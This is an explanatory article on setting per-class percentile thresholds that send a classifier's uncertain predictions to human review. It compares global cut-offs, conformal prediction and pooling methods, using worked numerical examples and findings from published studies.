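# Class-conditional percentile thresholds for sending uncertain predictions to human review

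## What does it mean to send uncertain predictions to human review?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. It might label photographs of steel by type of defect, or messages as spam or not spam. Classifiers make mistakes, so in many settings people check some of the predictions before anyone acts on them. Checking every prediction would remove most of the reason for using a classifier, so someone has to choose which ones to check.

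Human reviewers usually get the predictions the model is least sure about. A *global threshold* applies the same uncertainty cut-off to every class. *Class-conditional percentile thresholds* give each class its own cut-off, set at a chosen percentile of the uncertainty scores within that class, so that, for example, the most uncertain fifth of each class goes to a reviewer.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). The survey distinguishes two reasons for declining. An input may be ambiguous, meaning it lies where the model can't reliably tell the classes apart, or novel, meaning it looks unlike anything in the training data. Scores based on the model's own class probabilities mostly detect ambiguity, so a novel input may still get a confident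 label and never reach a reviewer, wherever the cut-off is set.

### Uncertainty scores

For each input, a typical classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The true class is the correct label, which is unknown until someone checks.

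An uncertainty score reduces the class probabilities to a single number that is higher when the model is less sure. For example, the classifier in *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into three classes: human-written, human-written but polished by a language model, and fully AI-generated. Suppose it gives a review probabilities of 0.51 for AI-generated, 0.48 for human-written and 0.01 for polished. By default, it labels the review "AI-generated", which amounts to accusing the reviewer when the odds are close to even. Three common scores apply to this prediction as follows.

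- **One minus the top probability** is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49.
- **The margin** is the gap between the top two probabilities, 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03. A small margin means an unsure model, so the uncertainty score is one minus the margin, 0.97.
- **Entropy** multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and flips the sign. Here that gives 0.34 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.74. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 1.10 when three classes share it equally.

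So the margin makes this prediction look almost as uncertain as a prediction can be, while entropy puts it at about two thirds of the maximum, because the model has all but ruled out the third class. Differences like this can change who gets reviewed. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, constructs two further predictions that top probability and margin rank in opposite orders. They are the second and third rows here:

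| Class probabilities | One minus top probability | One minus margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The three predictions rank differently in each column. A reviewer with time for only one would get the third row if they were ranked by entropy, and the first row if they were ranked by either of the other two scores. With two classes, the ranking is the same for all three scores because they rise and fall together. Kuboyama compared the scores on two image classifiers and two datasets, and each score was best in at least one of the four combinations. On some tasks, the choice of score hardly matters. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that top probability and entropy ranked 10,000 test images in almost exactly the same order.

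### What moving the cut-off does

A cut-off on the score determines which predictions go to human review. The *review load* is the number or share of predictions that people review, and the *automation rate* is the share that the system accepts without review. The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Research on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, uses other names for the last two. For example, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls the automation rate "coverage" and uses "selective risk" for the average loss on accepted inputs, which equals the residual error rate when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

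Lowering the uncertainty cut-off raises the review load and, if the score is any good, lowers the residual error rate. Gogulapati's experiment shows how fast. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Setting aside the images with the highest entropy leaves these errors behind:

| Share set aside for review | Errors among accepted images | Residual error rate | Errors caught per further 1,000 images |
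|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 708 of 10,000 | 7.08% | – |
| 10% | 281 of 9,000 | 3.12% | 427 |
| 20% | 98 of 8,000 | 1.23% | 183 |
| 30% | 43 of 7,000 | 0.61% | 55 |
| 50% | 8 of 5,000 | 0.16% | about 18 |

The first thousand images sent to review are worth a person's time, since the model's predictions are wrong for more than two in five of them. Raising the share of images reviewed from 30% to 50% would add more than fifty correct predictions for every mistake. Even when half of the images go to review, eight errors remain because the model made those predictions with high confidence.

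How many predictions to send to review depends on how much an hour of review costs and how much harm a missed error does. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat review as a fixed budget. The operator decides how many cases people can check, then looks for the thresholds that give the most correct decisions within that limit. They assume that reviewers never err, which is convenient but false. The residual error rate covers only the accepted predictions, so it leaves out reviewers' mistakes on the rest.

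### Why 0.90 is a bad place to start

Many systems use a fixed confidence cut-off. For example, they might accept a prediction if its top probability is at least 0.90 and otherwise send it to a person. The cut-off has a clear meaning if the model is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that predictions made at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. One minus the top probability is then the chance that the prediction is wrong.

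Models often miss this standard. On one set of 1,000 images, Gogulapati's classifier was overconfident, with an average top probability of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%. Overconfidence is the better-known failure, but models can also be underconfident, which can send reviewers more predictions than they can handle.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a system that inspects steel surfaces for six kinds of defect. Their rule sent an image to a person if its top probability was below 0.90 or its margin was below 0.10. The classifier got 268 of 270 test images right (99.26%), but the rule still sent 237 of the 270 (87.78%) to human review.

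The spread of confidence explains the result. The classifier was right on all 223 images with a top probability between 0.60 and 0.90, which averaged about 0.80. Both of its errors were among the 14 images below 0.60. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 checks, but nobody could have known that without the labels, and two errors are too few to set a threshold by. The 33 images that the system accepted were all correct, but that sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on such images has a lower bound of 89.43%. The margin test could never have added a case, because a top probability of at least 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 for the runner-up, which makes the margin at least 0.80. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe their thresholds as conservative prototype settings that a factory would need to recalibrate.

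A fixed cut-off can fail more completely when a language model states its confidence as a number. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five language models label teachers' messages using a list of 72 codes. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off at 0.9 would send every one of its labels to a person. Its confidence was still informative, because agreement with human coders rose from 27% at the low end of its range to 64% at the top, though agreement is only a rough stand-in for correctness. Google's Gemini Flash gave more than 91% of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or higher. Its agreement with the human coders barely changed between 0.5 and 0.9, so moving a cut-off within that range would mainly change how many labels people had to review.

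Fixed cut-offs sometimes work well. For the peer-review classifier of Duarte and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.80 left 79% of reviews automated, with 94.7% accuracy on those. The closeness of 0.80 and 79% is a coincidence. As Muric and Minton point out, the outcome depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on the threshold, and an operator can't infer that distribution from a threshold such as 0.90.

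### Percentiles, and what they promise

To set a percentile cut-off, the operator first decides what share of predictions people will review. The operator then runs the model on a *held-out set*, labelled examples not used in training, and sorts the uncertainty scores from lowest to highest. 80% of the scores are at or below the 80th percentile, which is the 800th score in a list of 1,000. If that is the cut-off, any new prediction with a higher score goes to a person. Setting the cut-off requires only the scores, not the labels.

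Flagging the most uncertain 20% of the steel images by top probability would have meant 54 checks, which would have included both errors. For GPT-4o, the cut-off would fall within the range of its stated confidences. *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data* (2020) describes a similar approach in a model of patient survival. The training procedure capped the share of "uncertain" patients at 25%, because too strict a threshold would leave many patients without a prediction and make the model much less useful in the clinic.

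A global percentile cut-off uses only the order of the scores. If an engineer recalibrates the model in a way that changes every confidence but keeps them in the same order, a percentile cut-off recomputed on the new scores flags the same cases as before, while a fixed cut-off of 0.90 may flag quite different ones. A percentile cut-off therefore tolerates poor calibration, but not poor ranking. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.93 and is right 93% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but neither kind of cut-off can separate its errors from its correct predictions.

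An 80th-percentile cut-off sends about 20% of future predictions to review, provided the future data resemble the held-out set. The exact share varies because of sampling noise. With 1,000 held-out examples, the long-run share will fall within roughly 2.5 percentage points of 20% about 95% of the time.

Even the share of predictions sent to review can miss its target when many scores are tied. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, studied the confidence that language models state in yes-or-no tasks. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the models used between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of 6, and in the median combination 58% of cases shared a single level. Suppose 58% of predictions have a confidence of 0.95, 30% have 0.90 and 12% have 0.80. An operator can then review 12% or 42% of the predictions, but no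 cut-off gives 20%. Asking the models for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tried. Recalibrating with an order-preserving formula doesn't help either, because equal scores stay equal. Choosing at random among the tied cases would bring the share to 20%, but it would find errors among those cases no better than chance.

A percentile threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among the accepted predictions. Gogulapati also tried a score based on distance, meaning how far an image's internal representation lies from the average for its predicted class. With the same classifier and images, and the most uncertain 20% set aside, entropy left 98 errors among the accepted images (1.23%) and distance left 269 (3.36%). A weak classifier also limits how low the error rate can go. If 40 of every 100 predictions are wrong and people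 check 20, even a perfect score that sends only wrong predictions leaves 20 errors among the remaining 80, an error rate of 25%.

An operator needs labels to guarantee an error rate. For each candidate cut-off, Gogulapati used labelled images to calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions, then chose the cut-off that accepted the most images while the bound stayed under 5%. This guarantees the error rate with 95% confidence, but only for similar data, and it doesn't fix how many predictions go to human review. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With 250, the bound was looser and the rule accepted only 70.84%.

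An operator who wants people to check a fifth of all predictions can set one threshold at the 80th percentile of all held-out scores, or a separate threshold at the 80th percentile within each predicted class. About 20% of predictions go to review either way, but the two methods select different cases. Gogulapati's classifier recognised 97.1% of the automobiles and 83.7% of the cats. A single threshold can fill much of the review queue with doubtful cats and let nearly every automobile through, whereas separate thresholds also send a fifth of the automobiles to a person.

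## How is a separate threshold set for each class?

The procedure needs a trained classifier, a held-out set and a percentile. With the 80th percentile it goes as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the held-out set, and record the predicted class and uncertainty score of each example.
2. Group the examples by predicted class.
3. Sort the scores within each group from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 80th percentile of each group as the threshold for that class. In a group of 500, this is the 400th score.
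5. For each new prediction, look up the threshold of its predicted class. If the score is higher than the threshold, send the prediction to a reviewer.

In this toy example, the model has labelled ten held-out images "cat" and ten "automobile". Each image's score is one minus its top probability, and the scores are invented.

| Predicted class | Sorted uncertainty scores | Threshold (8th of 10) |
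|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Automobile | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.005, 0.006, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.210 | 0.012 |

If the model labels a new image "automobile" with 95% confidence, the score is 0.05 and the system sends the image to a person. The system accepts a "cat" label with the same confidence. A global threshold at the 80th percentile of all twenty scores would be 0.20, and both images would pass. The class threshold only measures whether a confidence is unusually low for that class, so the "automobile" label may still be very likely to be right.

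The Python library scikit-fallback, which supports classifiers that may abstain, has code for the last step. In its *Source code for skfb.estimators._multi_threshold*, the user supplies one confidence threshold per class, and the program compares each top probability with the threshold of the predicted class. In the toy example, the thresholds would be 0.69 for cats and 0.988 for automobiles. The library can also search for thresholds by drawing random combinations (ten by default) and keeping the one that scores best in cross-validation. Anyone who wants percentile thresholds has to calculate them separately and pass them in.

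The 80th percentile is a convention, and a team with half the staff could use the 90th instead. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tried percentiles from 75 to 95. They kept the one with the best AUC on the accepted predictions (the chance that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it), provided that the share sent to experts stayed under a cap, by default 25%. *Taxonova* (2026) describes a program that identifies microbes from short stretches of DNA, with a default confidence cut-off of 0.8. It recommends choosing a target abstention rate and finding the cut-off that produces it on held-out data, because the same confidence value means different things for different stretches of DNA.

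### Predicted class or true class

Step 2 groups the held-out images by the label the model predicted. If the held-out set also has true labels, an operator could instead group the images by those, so that all the real cats are together. People use "class-conditional threshold" for both methods, so the two are easy to mix up.

When a new image arrives, only its predicted class is known, so a threshold for predicted cats can be applied immediately. This threshold sends about 20% of predicted cats to human review. Like a global percentile, it needs no true labels, so an operator can set it from thousands of recent unlabeled inputs.

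A threshold computed from actual cats doesn't determine what share of predicted cats goes to review. That group includes cats that the model classified as dogs and leaves out dogs that it classified as cats. Those dogs are among the errors that review is supposed to find.

This mix-up can occur in published methods. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 20 species of reef fish and gave each species its own confidence threshold. Images below the threshold were labelled "unsure" and left for people to identify. One goal was to misidentify less than 5% of each species' images. Their formula for choosing a species' threshold applies that threshold to all images that truly show the species. In use, however, a misidentified image is checked against the threshold of the species the model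 named, which may be much lower, so the error rate can exceed 5% even when the formula puts it below that. Even when Villon and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, an average of 6.66% remained misidentified. The mismatch may be only part of the reason, because they also dropped the limit for any species where no threshold could meet it.

### Testing every label against its own threshold

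Grouping by true class does work if the system tests every candidate label instead of only the top one, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set of candidate labels, built so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. The Mondrian version divides the held-out data into groups, here the true classes, and runs the procedure separately in each.

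Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, set out the calculation. The score of a candidate label is one minus the probability the model gives to that label, whether or not it is the top one. For each held-out example, take the score of its true label. Sort these scores within each true class. If a class has *n* held-out examples and the tolerated miss rate is α, the threshold for the class is the score at rank

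⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean "round up". For 80% label coverage, α is 0.2 and the rank is ⌈0.8(n + 1)⌉. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold for that label.

The guarantee is that, for every class *y*,

P(the set contains the true label | the true class is *y*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new example and the held-out examples of its class are random draws from the same population, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions among the held-out scores. The chance that it falls at or below rank *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), and the formula gives the smallest *k* for which *k*/(*n* + 1) is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, although the sets will then be large.

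Conformal prediction with one threshold for all classes guarantees only on average that its prediction sets contain the true label at the target rate. Ding and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a target of 90%. The sets contained the true label 89.8% of the time overall, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), a benchmark on 15 datasets, turns the sets into a review rule. If a set contains exactly one label, that label is accepted. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.05 for automobile. Cat then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.30, dog if its probability is at least 0.40, and automobile if its probability is at least 0.95.

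| Cat | Dog | Automobile | Labels in the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | cat | accepted as cat |
| 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | cat, dog | review |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | none | review |
| 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | cat | accepted as cat |

The third image goes to a person even though the model gives its label a probability of 80%, because real automobiles nearly always get a higher probability than that. For the fourth image, the model's top label is "dog", but its probability of 0.38 is below the dog threshold, while 0.35 is enough for "cat". The system therefore accepts "cat", the model's second-ranked label, even though none of the three labels has a high probability. An operator can prevent this by requiring that the single accepted label also be the predicted class.

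In the predicted-class rule, the number 80 sets the share of predictions that skip review, whereas here it sets label coverage. The review load depends on how many sets are empty or hold several labels, which nobody chooses directly. Label coverage of 80% also doesn't limit the error rate among accepted predictions to 20%. Suppose 80 of 100 images have the true label in their set, but 40 of those sets also contain a second label and go to review. If the other 20 images each have a set with one wrong label, the system accepts 60 images and gets a third of them wrong, even though label coverage is still 80%. Ding and colleagues used a target of 90% throughout their experiments, and a system that acts on single labels without a check would have reason to set its target at least that high.

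### Percentiles of correct predictions, and thresholds set by error rate

A third variant computes each class's percentile from correct predictions only. Aperstein and colleagues did this with their X-rays so that each threshold would mark a level of uncertainty at which the model had usually been right. Grouping these predictions by predicted or true class gives the same thresholds, since the two classes match when a prediction is correct, but the operator needs true labels to know which predictions are correct.

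This variant normally sends more than the nominal 20% to review. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of its predictions for a class, and a share *e* of its wrong predictions score above the threshold. The review rate is then

0.2*a* + *e*(1 − *a*).

If 90% of the predictions for a class are right and 70% of the errors score above the threshold, the review rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%. If only 60% are right, the rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 40%. Less accurate classes therefore get more review, and nobody has to decide how much more. The rate falls below 20% only if wrong predictions are less likely than correct ones to score above the threshold, which would make the score useless. These figures don't apply directly to the X-ray system, where one image can show several of four conditions and goes to an expert only if the model is unsure about all four.

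Thresholds for different classes can be far apart. For each species in the fish data, Villon and colleagues reported the confidence that 95% of correct identifications exceeded. Among damselfish, it was 86.74% for *Chromis ternatensis* and 99.99% for *Abudefduf vaigiensis*.

In species identification, researchers more often choose a tolerable error rate for each class and accept whatever review rate follows. Justen, Carlsmith and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of public submitted tick images*, applied the method of Villon and colleagues to photographs of three North American ticks, with a 5% limit on misidentification. The share left for experts was 3.7% for the American dog tick, 12.0% for the black-legged tick and 35.6% for the lone star tick (43.8% elsewhere in the same paper). Thresholds at the 80th percentile would have sent a fifth of each species' images to review, which is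 about five times as many dog tick images as the error limit required.

*Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions* (2026) sets a separate confidence cut-off for each species in recordings labelled by BirdNET, a program that identifies birds by sound. Each cut-off is the score at which a label had a 95% chance of being right, and labels below it were discarded. A cut-off of 0.41 kept 67% of the Pacific Wren labels, while a cut-off of 0.87 kept 6% of the Townsend's Warbler labels. An 80th-percentile rule would have accepted 80% of the labels for each species, presumably including many wrong ones for Townsend's Warbler.

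Thresholds of this kind take more work to set than a percentile of predicted-class scores, which doesn't require anyone to listen to recordings. People listened to 200 samples for each of 29 species, which took about 160 hours. *Phenological shifts of low-latitude frogs over 15 years* (2026) set a separate cut-off for every combination of species and recording site, again from 200 checked detections each, so the work grows with the number of sites as well as species.

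### How many examples a class needs

Each class threshold is computed from that class's held-out examples alone, rather than from the whole held-out set as a global threshold is. If the class is small, an unlucky sample can put the threshold too high or too low, and it stays wrong for every future prediction until someone recomputes it.

The distribution of this error is known exactly. Suppose a class has *n* held-out examples with no tied scores, and the threshold is the score at rank *k* = ⌈0.8(n + 1)⌉. The share of new cases at or below the threshold then follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. Its mean is *k*/(*n* + 1), and its variance is approximately 0.16/(*n* + 2). Ding and colleagues give this result for label coverage within a true class, but the same reasoning about ranks applies to the review rate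 within a predicted class.

| Held-out examples in the class | Rank of the threshold | Average share flagged | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of held-out sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 (does not exist) | – | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 20.0% | 16.3 points | 1% to 60% |
| 20 | 17 | 19.0% | 8.4 points | 6% to 38% |
| 50 | 41 | 19.6% | 5.5 points | 10% to 31% |
| 500 | 401 | 20.0% | 1.8 points | 17% to 24% |

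"Flagged" means above the threshold. With only 20 examples of a class, an operator who asks to flag a fifth of it could easily flag a tenth or a third. Keeping the rate within about 5 percentage points of its target, at two standard deviations, takes roughly 250 examples per class. The ordinary percentile, which omits the "+ 1" and the rounding up, also flags slightly too many. In the toy example with ten cats, it sets the threshold at the 8th score, which would flag 27% of future cats on average (3/11). The conformal rank sets it at the 9th score, which would flag 18%. The difference hardly matters in a class of 500.

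With many classes, some thresholds will be badly off by chance. For a class with ten held-out examples and a 90% target, Ding and colleagues calculate a probability of about 10.7% that the true label coverage is below 80%. Among 1,000 such classes, about 107 would fall below that level. The guarantee still holds because it is an average over all the held-out sets that an operator might have drawn, but the operator's thresholds come from only one of those sets.

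With three examples and an 80% target, the rank is 4, but there is no fourth score, so the conformal convention is to make the threshold infinite. This preserves the guarantee but has opposite effects on the two review rules. If the operator groups by predicted class, no score can exceed the threshold, so every prediction of the rare class skips review. If the operator uses conformal sets, the rare label enters every set. Any image for which another label also qualifies then has at least two labels and goes to a person, which can flood the review queue. If no other label qualifies, the system accepts the image as a member of the rare class, so it can mislabel the oddest images.

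When thresholds are set by predicted class, the simplest fix for a class with too few scores is to collect more, since scores need no labels. If a class makes up 1% of predictions, 25,000 unlabelled inputs yield about 250 scores. Until there are enough, people can check every prediction of that class, which takes little work because there are few of them. A shortage is harder to fix for conformal thresholds because they need labelled examples.

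### Pooling and shrinking

One remedy is to let similar classes share a threshold. Ding and colleagues split the held-out set in two. With the first part, they describe each class by several percentiles of its scores and use a standard clustering algorithm to group classes with similar percentiles. With the second part, they set one threshold for each cluster from the pooled scores of its classes. Classes with too few examples to place go into a "null" cluster, which gets the threshold for the whole dataset.

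Pooling weakens the promise. The guarantee now holds for each cluster, and one member can fall short while another makes up for it. If the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε (the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves), then label coverage for each class is at least 1 − α − ε. In practice the exchange was a good one on ImageNet with a 90% target:

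| Average held-out examples per class | Method | Average labels per set | Average distance from 90% label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One threshold | 1.9 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | One per class | 354.4 | 7.7 points |
| 10 | One per cluster | 2.5 | 4.9 points |
| 50 | One threshold | 1.9 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | One per class | 5.1 | 3.4 points |
| 50 | One per cluster | 2.6 | 3.1 points |

With ten examples per class, separate thresholds did worse than a single one even at keeping each class's coverage close to the target, which is their purpose. The average set contained 354 labels, so a rule that accepts only single-label sets would have sent a huge number of images to human review. Based on these experiments and three other image datasets, Ding and colleagues suggest a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, thresholds shared within clusters of classes at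 around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has at least 100. They add that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

Classes can also be clustered by a known hierarchy instead of by their scores, such as by pooling the species of a genus. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) tries both and concludes that grouping by score distribution suits conformal prediction best, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the process behind the data. A hierarchy also helps with very rare classes, because it can place a class that has no scores to cluster.

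Another remedy is to pull each class threshold towards the global one. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study datasets where a few classes are very common and most are rare. Their method, INTERP-Q, takes a weighted average:

threshold used = τ × class threshold + (1 − τ) × global threshold,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and 1 replaces any infinite class threshold. Applied to the toy automobiles with τ at 0.5, it would give (0.012 + 0.20)/2 = 0.106. The automobile review rate would then no longer be 20%, because it would move towards whatever the global threshold produces. That is the price of a steadier threshold. INTERP-Q uses the same τ for every class, so a class with 5,000 examples moves as far towards the global threshold as one with five would from the same starting point, although it has much less need to.

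On Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, a single threshold with a 90% target produced sets averaging 1.57 species, but for 421 species the sets contained the true label less than half the time. Separate thresholds reduced that number to zero but raised the average set size to 780 species. Setting τ at 0.99 instead of 1 cut the average to 7.6. The drop is probably so large because of the rare species. The classifier assigns them probabilities near zero, so their scores cluster just below 1 and a slightly lower threshold excludes most of them. In theory, the averaging weakens the overall guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% here, but Ding, Fermanian and Salmon found label coverage close to 90% in their experiments.

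Another option is to keep one threshold and change the score. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon divide each label's probability by how common the class is, so rare labels enter a set more easily. On the plants, this gave an average of 2.57 species per set and reduced the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, penalise common classes when the model ranks them low among its candidates. They argue that clusters don't solve the problem when common classes dominate the held-out set, since the thresholds for rare classes still rest on very little data. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, one form of their penalty reduced the gap between class-level label coverage and the target from 19.00% to 15.86%.

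Many classes have very few held-out examples. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report that the median class has three in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, a larger collection of plants and animals. At an 80% target, so few examples would leave at least half the classes in each dataset without a finite threshold. Octadion and colleagues predict the missing thresholds from the classifier's final layer, which holds a list of weights for each class. Classes with similar weights are easy to confuse. Using the classes with enough data, they learn how the layout of these weights relates to the difference between the class threshold and the global one, then use that relation to estimate the difference for the rest.

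The estimates are rough, and applying them in full did harm. Using about a tenth of the predicted difference worked best. On ImageNet classes with no held-out examples, this raised the lowest label coverage of any class by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). On iNaturalist, the method set the correction to zero, so those classes kept the global threshold. Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than roughly 35 test examples per class, they couldn't detect an improvement in the worst class even when they chose thresholds using the test labels. An operator therefore can't tell whether a separate threshold is helping a class that small.

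## Which classes fill the review queue under each rule?

Every prediction has exactly one predicted class, so an operator can work out the total review load class by class. If *p*(*c*) is the share of predictions that name class *c*, and *r*(*c*) is the review rate of that class, then

review load = the sum, over all predicted classes, of *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*).

Suppose 60% of predictions are "cat" and 40% are "automobile". If people review 30% of the cat predictions and 5% of the automobile predictions, they review 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20% of all predictions.

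Separate thresholds at the 80th percentile send 20% of each class to review, and therefore 20% of all predictions. A global threshold at the 80th percentile of all scores gives the same total, but usually from unequal class rates, such as the 30% and 5% above. The rules differ in which predictions they send to reviewers, but they need the same number of reviews, apart from sampling noise and ties, as long as new data have the same class mix as the held-out set.

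With separate thresholds, the queue has the same class mix as the predictions, so a class that makes up 80% of predictions also makes up 80% of the queue. With a global threshold, a class's share of the queue is its share of predictions multiplied by *r*(*c*)/0.20, so a class with a review rate *r*(*c*) of 60% has a share of the queue three times its share of predictions.

Review rates can vary most in small classes. If 20% of all predictions go to review and one class makes up 80% of predictions, that class's review rate can't exceed 25%, because at 25% it fills the whole queue. A class with 5% of predictions can have any review rate from 0% to 100%. Replacing separate thresholds with a global one can therefore change a rare class's review rate from 20% to 100%, or to 0%.

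### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier makes 10,000 predictions across three classes and gets 585 wrong. Class A is common and easy, while class C is rare and two in five of its predictions are wrong. Both rules use the 80th percentile.

| Predicted class | Predictions | Wrong | Threshold | Sent to review | Errors caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
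| A | 8,000 | 160 | Global | 800 (10%) | 120 | 0.56% |
| A | 8,000 | 160 | Separate | 1,600 (20%) | 140 | 0.31% |
| B | 1,500 | 225 | Global | 750 (50%) | 200 | 3.3% |
| B | 1,500 | 225 | Separate | 300 (20%) | 120 | 8.75% |
| C | 500 | 200 | Global | 450 (90%) | 195 | 10% |
| C | 500 | 200 | Separate | 100 (20%) | 60 | 35% |
| All | 10,000 | 585 | Global | 2,000 (20%) | 515 | 0.88% |
| All | 10,000 | 585 | Separate | 2,000 (20%) | 320 | 3.3% |

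Both rules rank the predictions within a class in the same order, so the smaller batch from each class is always part of the larger one. Reviewers therefore see the same 1,200 predictions under both rules: 800 from A, 300 from B and 100 from C. Switching from the global threshold to separate ones changes the other 800 places in the queue, replacing 450 Bs with 80 errors and 350 Cs with 135 errors by 800 As with 20 errors. Reviewers check the same number of predictions but find 195 fewer errors, because in this example the uncertain predictions and the errors are concentrated in B and C.

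Separate thresholds slightly help people who rely on accepted A labels, since the residual error rate for A falls from 0.56% to 0.31%, but they do much more harm to people who rely on accepted C labels, more than a third of which are now wrong. The global threshold keeps the error rate for accepted C labels to 10% by accepting only 50 of the 500 C predictions, so the classifier saves almost no work on that class.

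About 26% of the predictions in the global queue are wrong, compared with 16% in the queue from separate thresholds. Four in five cases in the second queue are class A, and the model labelled 91% of those correctly.

### Rare classes under a single cut-off

A global threshold often has the same effect on real classifiers. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify 759 species of diatoms in microscope images. Diatoms are algae, and biologists assess a river's water by which species live in it. After correcting the model's overconfidence, the researchers accepted a label only if the model's top probability was at least 0.934. This cut-off sent 33.8% of the test images to experts, including every image of three species they name, each of which made up less than 0.3% of the training images.

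Those three example species are weaker evidence about rarity than they may seem. With 759 species, the average species has 0.13% of the images, so a species with just under 0.3% would be above average. The average species also has only about nine test images, so a review rate of 100% can be based on very few images.

The model classified 95% of the 7,090 test images correctly, leaving about 355 errors, while the cut-off sent about 2,400 images to experts. Even if those included every error, more than four in five of the labels that experts checked were already correct. The macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives each species equal weight, rose from 90.35% on all images to 99.01% on the accepted ones. Part of that improvement presumably comes from difficult species dropping out of the average, since a species with no accepted images can't be scored.

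N'gadi and colleagues conclude that biodiversity assessment needs "class-conditional logic", though they don't test any. They may not mean equal percentiles, because they regard the heavy review of rare species as a safeguard. For the same workload, separate percentile thresholds would send experts about a third of the predictions for each species and accept the rest, even for species the model has barely learned to recognize. Their held-out set also has fewer than four images per species, too few to set separate thresholds.

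*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods of abstaining. Seven of its datasets are two-class problems in which the rarer class makes up no more than about a quarter of the examples. The measure is the rare class's share of accepted cases divided by its share of all cases, so a value of 1 means the method accepts both classes at the same rate. At an automation rate of 70%, the average value was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. A value of 0.5 means the system accepts 35% of the rare class (0.5 × 70%) and sends the other 65% to people, compared with 30% of all cases. The most uneven method had a value of 0.375, so it sent about 74% of the rare class to review. Two methods, AUCross and PlugInAUC, kept the value close to 1.

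A class's scarcity in the training data seems to be one reason it is over-represented in the review queue. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) varied the proportion of majority-class examples in the training set and tracked which cases the system sent to human review. The minority class was over-represented among those cases under every strategy tested, including the simple one based on the top probability.

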